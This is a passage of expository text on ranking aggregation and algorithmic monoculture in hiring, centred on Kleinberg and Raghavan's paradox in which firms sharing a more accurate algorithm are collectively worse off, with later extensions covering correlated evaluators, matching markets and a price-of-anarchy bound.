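On a longer list, checking a few pairs whose correct order is known can expose a widespread false belief. The 78 students' combined rankings of ten rivers had at least 11 of the 45 pairs wrong, when independent mistakes would be expected to produce about two. Checking ten pairs at random would have exposed at least one error 96 percent of the time, and between two and three errors on average. If only two pairs had been wrong, the same check would have found fewer than one error on average.

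Known items can also help to correct a bias. If judges consistently rank famous rivers too high, we can estimate by how much and adjust their other rankings, provided the bias is similar for rivers whose lengths we don't know. The known items should therefore resemble the rest. If we test judges only on famous rivers, we may miss a false belief about obscure ones. If the judges recognise the test items, they may also look up those answers and guess the others.

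## Is one accurate shared ranking better than several independent, less accurate ones?

Shared mistakes also matter when each ranking leads to a separate decision. Two firms hiring from the same pool of candidates can each rely on their own interviewer, or both can buy a ranking from the same software vendor. The vendor's ranking may be more accurate than either interviewer's, but if it overrates a candidate, it does so for both firms.

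Firms share rankings in practice. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied four million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, and found that 42 of the vendor's models each screened applicants for more than one company. The study measured how often the same people were rejected everywhere, but not how good the hires were. The work on the quality of hires is theoretical and starts with Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 paper.

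### Two firms, two hires

In their model, two firms each hire one candidate. Each firm first chooses between a private ranking by its own human evaluator and an algorithmic ranking that is the same for both firms. The two human rankings are independent and equally accurate, and the algorithmic ranking is more accurate than either. The firms then hire in random order. The first firm hires the top candidate in its chosen ranking, and the second hires the top remaining candidate in its chosen ranking.

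Suppose candidates A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. All the rankings follow the Mallows model, with φ = 0.5 for the humans and 0.46 for the algorithm. A firm can then expect to hire a candidate with the following value:

| Firm's ranking | Other firm's ranking | If it hires first | If it hires second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 1.472 | 1.000 | 1.236 |
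| Private | Algorithm | 1.429 | 1.029 | 1.229 |
| Algorithm | Private | 1.472 | 1.082 | 1.277 |
| Private | Private | 1.429 | 1.054 | 1.241 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. If the other firm uses the algorithm, a firm gets 1.236 by using it too and 1.229 by using a private ranking. If the other firm uses a private ranking, the values are 1.277 and 1.241. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm and get 1.236 each, less than the 1.241 each would get if the algorithm didn't exist. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

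The shared ranking lowers the value of the second hire. With these values, the candidate ranked second is worth exactly 1 on average, no matter how accurate the algorithm is. A second firm using its own, less accurate ranking hires a candidate worth more than 1 on average, even after the first firm has hired the algorithm's top choice.

### Why an independent ranking helps the second firm

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the paradox arises whenever two conditions hold. The first, preference for the first position, requires that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate in either ranking is still worth more, on average, than the second candidate in that ranking. With φ = 0.5, the first candidate is normally worth 0.43 more than the second. If the other ranking puts someone else first, the difference shrinks to 0.095, which still satisfies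 the condition.

This condition holds exactly when the second firm prefers an independent ranking to a shared one of equal accuracy. If the two independent rankings agree on the best candidate, the second firm takes its own second choice, which is worth as much on average as the second choice in a shared ranking. If they disagree, which happens 57 percent of the time in the example, the second firm gets its first choice and gains 0.095 on average. Its overall average gain from independence is therefore 0.57 × 0.095 = 0.054.

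Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate this with a committee that wants to hire two people. It ranks the candidates and hires the top one. It can then hire the runner-up, or meet again, make a fresh ranking and hire the remaining candidate it ranks highest. If the first condition holds, the committee should meet again, even though it will be no more accurate the second time.

In the three-candidate example, the whole gain comes from cases where the first firm hires B:

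| Candidate already hired | Remaining pair | Right order in the same ranking | Right order in a fresh ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| B | A and C | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| C | A and B | 66.7% | 66.7% |

A and C count as neighbours once a Mallows ranking has put B first, but not in a fresh ranking of all three candidates. The gain therefore disappears unless the committee ranks B again after hiring B. A real committee seems very unlikely to do this, so the example is better evidence that the paradox is possible than that it is common.

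### Why both firms adopt the algorithm anyway

The second condition, preference for weaker competition, requires that the firm hiring second do better when the firm hiring first uses a less accurate ranking. In the example, a second firm with a private ranking gets 1.054 if the first firm also used a private ranking, but only 1.029 if the first firm used the algorithm, because a firm using the algorithm hires A more often.

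To see how the conditions produce the paradox, suppose an algorithm starts out as accurate as the humans and gradually improves. At first, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm prefers to keep its own ranking, because independence is worth more than the small difference in accuracy. Eventually the algorithm becomes accurate enough that the firm would do equally well by adopting it. But by the second condition, a firm that keeps its own ranking does better when its competitor does the same than when its competitor uses the algorithm. Both firms would therefore be better off without the algorithm. If it improves slightly more, each firm strictly prefers to adopt it, but both are still worse off than they would be without it.

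When the humans have φ = 0.5, both firms adopt any algorithm with φ below about 0.468, but they benefit from it only if φ is below about 0.450. The paradox occurs in the narrow range between these values, where the algorithm orders between 68.1 and 69.0 percent of pairs of neighbouring candidates correctly, compared with 66.7 percent for the humans. A much better algorithm makes both firms better off. If the algorithm is barely better than the humans, one firm may adopt it while the other keeps its private ranking, or each firm may choose at random.

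Even when the paradox occurs, the total value of the two hires is higher if one firm uses the algorithm than if both use private rankings. When the algorithm has φ = 0.46, the hires are worth 2.505 in total if one firm uses it, 2.483 if neither does, and 2.472 if both do. But the firm without the algorithm gains by adopting it, so use by only one firm doesn't last.

### The answer depends on the noise

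Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that both conditions always hold for the Mallows model with the Kendall distance, whatever the candidates' values. So for any human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though this leaves them worse off.

Random-utility models are less uniform:

| Noise | Does the paradox arise? |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | Proved for three candidates, open for more |
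| Laplace | Proved for three candidates; the first condition can fail with 15 |
| Gumbel (Plackett-Luce) | Never |

Laplace noise has a sharper peak than Gaussian noise and produces large errors more often. In all three cases, the question is whether a ranking becomes less reliable about the remaining candidates once we know who came first. If the evaluator perceived the first candidate's value as a, they must have perceived every other candidate's value as less than a. With Gaussian noise, lowering this upper limit always makes the order of two remaining candidates less reliable, so a fresh ranking without the limit is better. With Laplace noise, the order of two candidates is no better than a coin flip if the limit is below both of their true values.

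With Gumbel noise, independent rankings have no advantage over a shared ranking of the same accuracy. Plackett-Luce judges pick candidates one by one with fixed relative odds, so after the first pick, continuing with the same ranking is equivalent to starting a new one. If candidates A, B and C have values 2, 1 and 0 and σ = 1, A comes ahead of C 88 percent of the time, both in a fresh ranking and in a ranking that starts with B. Each firm should therefore use the most accurate ranking it can get.

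Gaussian and Gumbel noise produce rankings so similar that they are hard to tell apart in real data, yet the paradox provably arises with one and never with the other. An employer therefore could not tell whether the paradox applies by checking that one of the models fits reasonably well. The difference in expected value must be small, however, when the rankings are so similar.

Sharing a ranking can even be better than using independent ones. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's counterexamples, candidates A, B and C are worth 1.75, 0.5 and 0. For each candidate, the evaluator has a 5% chance of overestimating the value by 1, a 5% chance of underestimating it by 1, and is otherwise correct. A ranking that puts A first is slightly more likely than a new, independent ranking to have B and C in the right order, because overrating C sometimes puts C first instead of A. The second firm therefore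 gains by using its competitor's ranking, but by less than 0.001.

The second condition can fail too. In another counterexample, candidates A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0, and the errors are usually 1 in either direction but occasionally 10. A more accurate competitor is no more likely to hire A, only more likely to hire B instead of C. This helps the second firm, which almost always picks A over C when B is gone, but picks B over A about a quarter of the time when C is gone. These examples use artificial noise, though Kleinberg and Raghavan note that smooth distributions can come arbitrarily close to it. Simulation can test both conditions for any particular noise distribution and set of values.

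### How much the firms lose

In the three-candidate example, the firms lose less than half a percent by adopting the algorithm. Even at the point where they are just willing to adopt it, the loss is only 0.8 percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another three-candidate example, with Gaussian noise and values drawn from a uniform distribution centred on zero, where the loss is about 4 percent.

Percentages like these depend on where we set zero. If we subtract 1 from every value in the example, so that the candidates are worth 1, 0 and −1, the firms choose as before, but the loss rises to just over 2 percent because the total is smaller. A negative value is reasonable if a worker can cost more than they produce. With the original values and a wage of 1.238 per candidate, two firms with private rankings would make an average profit of 0.003 each, and two firms sharing the algorithm would lose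 0.002 each. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that the paradox can turn a gain into a loss, so the ratio between the two outcomes has no general limit if values can be negative.

They also advise caution about the result for the Mallows model. Because the model's error rates don't depend on the candidates' values, the harm can be arbitrarily large. In the example, the gain from independence is 0.027 times the difference in value between A and C. If A were worth 2,000 instead of 2, the gain would be about 54 instead of 0.054, because evaluators in the model would still confuse A and C just as often. A judge with Gaussian noise and the same σ would almost never confuse them, so both firms' rankings would nearly always start with A.

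The paradox can persist with more than two firms. Kleinberg and Raghavan computed a case with three firms and four candidates whose values were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5 for the algorithm and 0.57 for the humans, all three firms adopt the algorithm and get 0.551 each, but they would have got 0.552 with private rankings. They have no general proof for more than two firms.

Firms' choices also become harder to predict. When five firms hire in a known order from six candidates, the first always uses the algorithm if it is more accurate than a private ranking. The other four can each use either one, and each of the 16 possible patterns is optimal for some combination of accuracies. A firm may therefore do best with a private ranking even though the firms just before and after it do best with the algorithm.

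### Private rankings that are not independent

The case for private rankings assumes that the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, call this implausible. They cite evidence that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents, and they note that different companies' algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, now describes the gap it found between shared and private rankings as modest.

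A little correlation between the interviewers is enough to reverse the result in the three-candidate example. Suppose both interviewers sometimes rely on the same reference letters and produce identical rankings, and otherwise rank independently. Each time they rely on the same letters, the firms lose the 0.054 that independence adds. If this happens more than about 21 percent of the time, the firms do better with the algorithm.

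A shared ranking can also contain the information from all the independent ones. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates, with Gaussian values and noise half as large as their spread. They compared independent estimates, a single shared estimate of the same accuracy, and a shared average of all the firms' independent estimates. Firms made the best hires with the shared average, slightly worse ones with independent estimates, and worse ones still with the single shared estimate.

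In the three-candidate example, pooling brings no gain, because two firms that hire from their own rankings already leave out the candidate who looks worst, or tied for worst, on both rankings together. In a larger market, each hire uses only part of the available information, so pooling could help more. But to build a pooled ranking, a vendor would have to collect every hiring manager's opinion, which Hedden and Raghavan say might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

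### Many firms

Independence can matter much more in a large market. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which many firms evaluate applicants with random-utility noise and applicants have their own preferences among firms. In this model, firms that share one evaluation select worse applicants than firms that evaluate independently when the noise is well behaved, but sharing places more applicants at their first-choice firm.

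As Hedden and Raghavan explain, an applicant in this model gets a job if at least one firm's estimate is above a common cutoff, so only the applicant's highest estimate matters. If very large errors are rare enough, as with Gaussian noise, the highest of a great many estimates reveals who is better, and the chance that only the best applicants get jobs approaches 1 as the number of firms grows.

With heavy-tailed noise, enormous errors are common enough to determine the highest estimate. Hedden and Raghavan credit *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) with proving that independent evaluations then amount to a lottery in the limit. Gumbel noise falls exactly between the two cases: the highest of many estimates has the same spread as a single one, so adding firms neither helps nor hurts. This agrees with the two-firm result for Plackett-Luce.

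The gap in Peng and Garg's model can be large partly because the firms cannot choose which evaluation to use. A firm that could choose might benefit from finding good applicants that the shared ranking misses.

### A limit on the damage

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) bound how much total value can be lost when firms choose which ranking to use. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The 2026 model allows any number of firms and candidates, and any mix of shared and private rankings of different accuracy. They prove that the best achievable total value is at most twice the total in any equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no firm can gain by switching rankings on its own. The ratio of the best achievable total to the total in the worst equilibrium is called the price of anarchy.

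In the three-candidate example, the total is highest, at 2.505, when one firm uses the algorithm. The equilibrium total is 2.472. The ratio of the best total to the equilibrium total is 1.014, far below the limit of 2.

The proof compares the firms' hires in the best arrangement with their hires in equilibrium. Some of the candidates hired in the best arrangement will already have been taken in equilibrium by firms that hire earlier. If those candidates account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total is at least half of it, because it includes their value. Otherwise, more than half of the best total comes from candidates who are still available when their firm's turn comes. Each of those firms could switch to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement and hire that candidate or someone higher on the list. Since no firm gains by switching in equilibrium, the equilibrium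 total is again at least half of the best total.

The first step requires that no candidate have a negative value, since otherwise the other hires could cancel out the value of the good ones. This is why the bound doesn't contradict the example where the firms went from a profit to a loss.

The second step requires that candidates higher on the list be at least as good, on average, as those lower down. To guarantee this, Kleinberg and colleagues require the rankings to be stochastically consistent, meaning that swapping two correctly ordered candidates never makes a ranking more probable. The Kendall version of the Mallows model has this property, as do random-utility models with Gaussian, Gumbel or Laplace noise.

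A Mallows model with another distance is stochastically consistent if and only if swapping two correctly ordered items never brings a ranking closer to the true order. The Kendall distance, the Spearman distance and the footrule meet this condition, but the Cayley and Hamming distances don't. For example, if the true order is ABC, swapping the correctly ordered B and C in the ranking BCA gives CBA, which has every pair in the wrong order. But CBA is one swap from the true order and BCA is two, so the Cayley model makes CBA more probable. The Hamming model also makes CBA more probable, because CBA has two items out of place and BCA has three.

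The limit of 2 can't be lowered in general. Suppose only two of a huge number of candidates have any value, one worth 1 and the other slightly less. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first and everyone else in random order. Another puts both good candidates in the first n places, where n is the number of firms, so the firms will hire both if they all use it. But each firm prefers the first ranking, which is certain to identify the best candidate, in case it gets to hire first. In equilibrium, the firms hire the best candidate and almost certainly miss the other. With many firms, the best possible total value is nearly twice what they get. Both rankings are shared, so the loss comes from the firms' choice of ranking rather than from a lack of independence.

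If the rankings are not stochastically consistent, the ratio can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which the shared ranking puts a good candidate first, followed by worthless ones. The firms' private rankings start with a series of other candidates, ordered from least to most valuable, and the last of these is the best candidate of all. Every firm gains by using the shared ranking, because it might hire first and get the good candidate. But when all the firms use it, only the first to hire gets anyone of value. If they had all used their private rankings, they would have hired the whole series, including the best candidate.

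Small violations do less harm. If the correct order of two candidates is always at least 1 − δ times as probable as the wrong one, the ratio is at most

1 + 1/(1 − δ)².

This gives 2 when δ = 0, about 2.6 when δ = 0.2 and 5 when δ = 0.5. An evaluator prejudiced against some group of candidates could have a δ above 0, because they may be more likely to rank a candidate from that group below a worse candidate from outside it than above.
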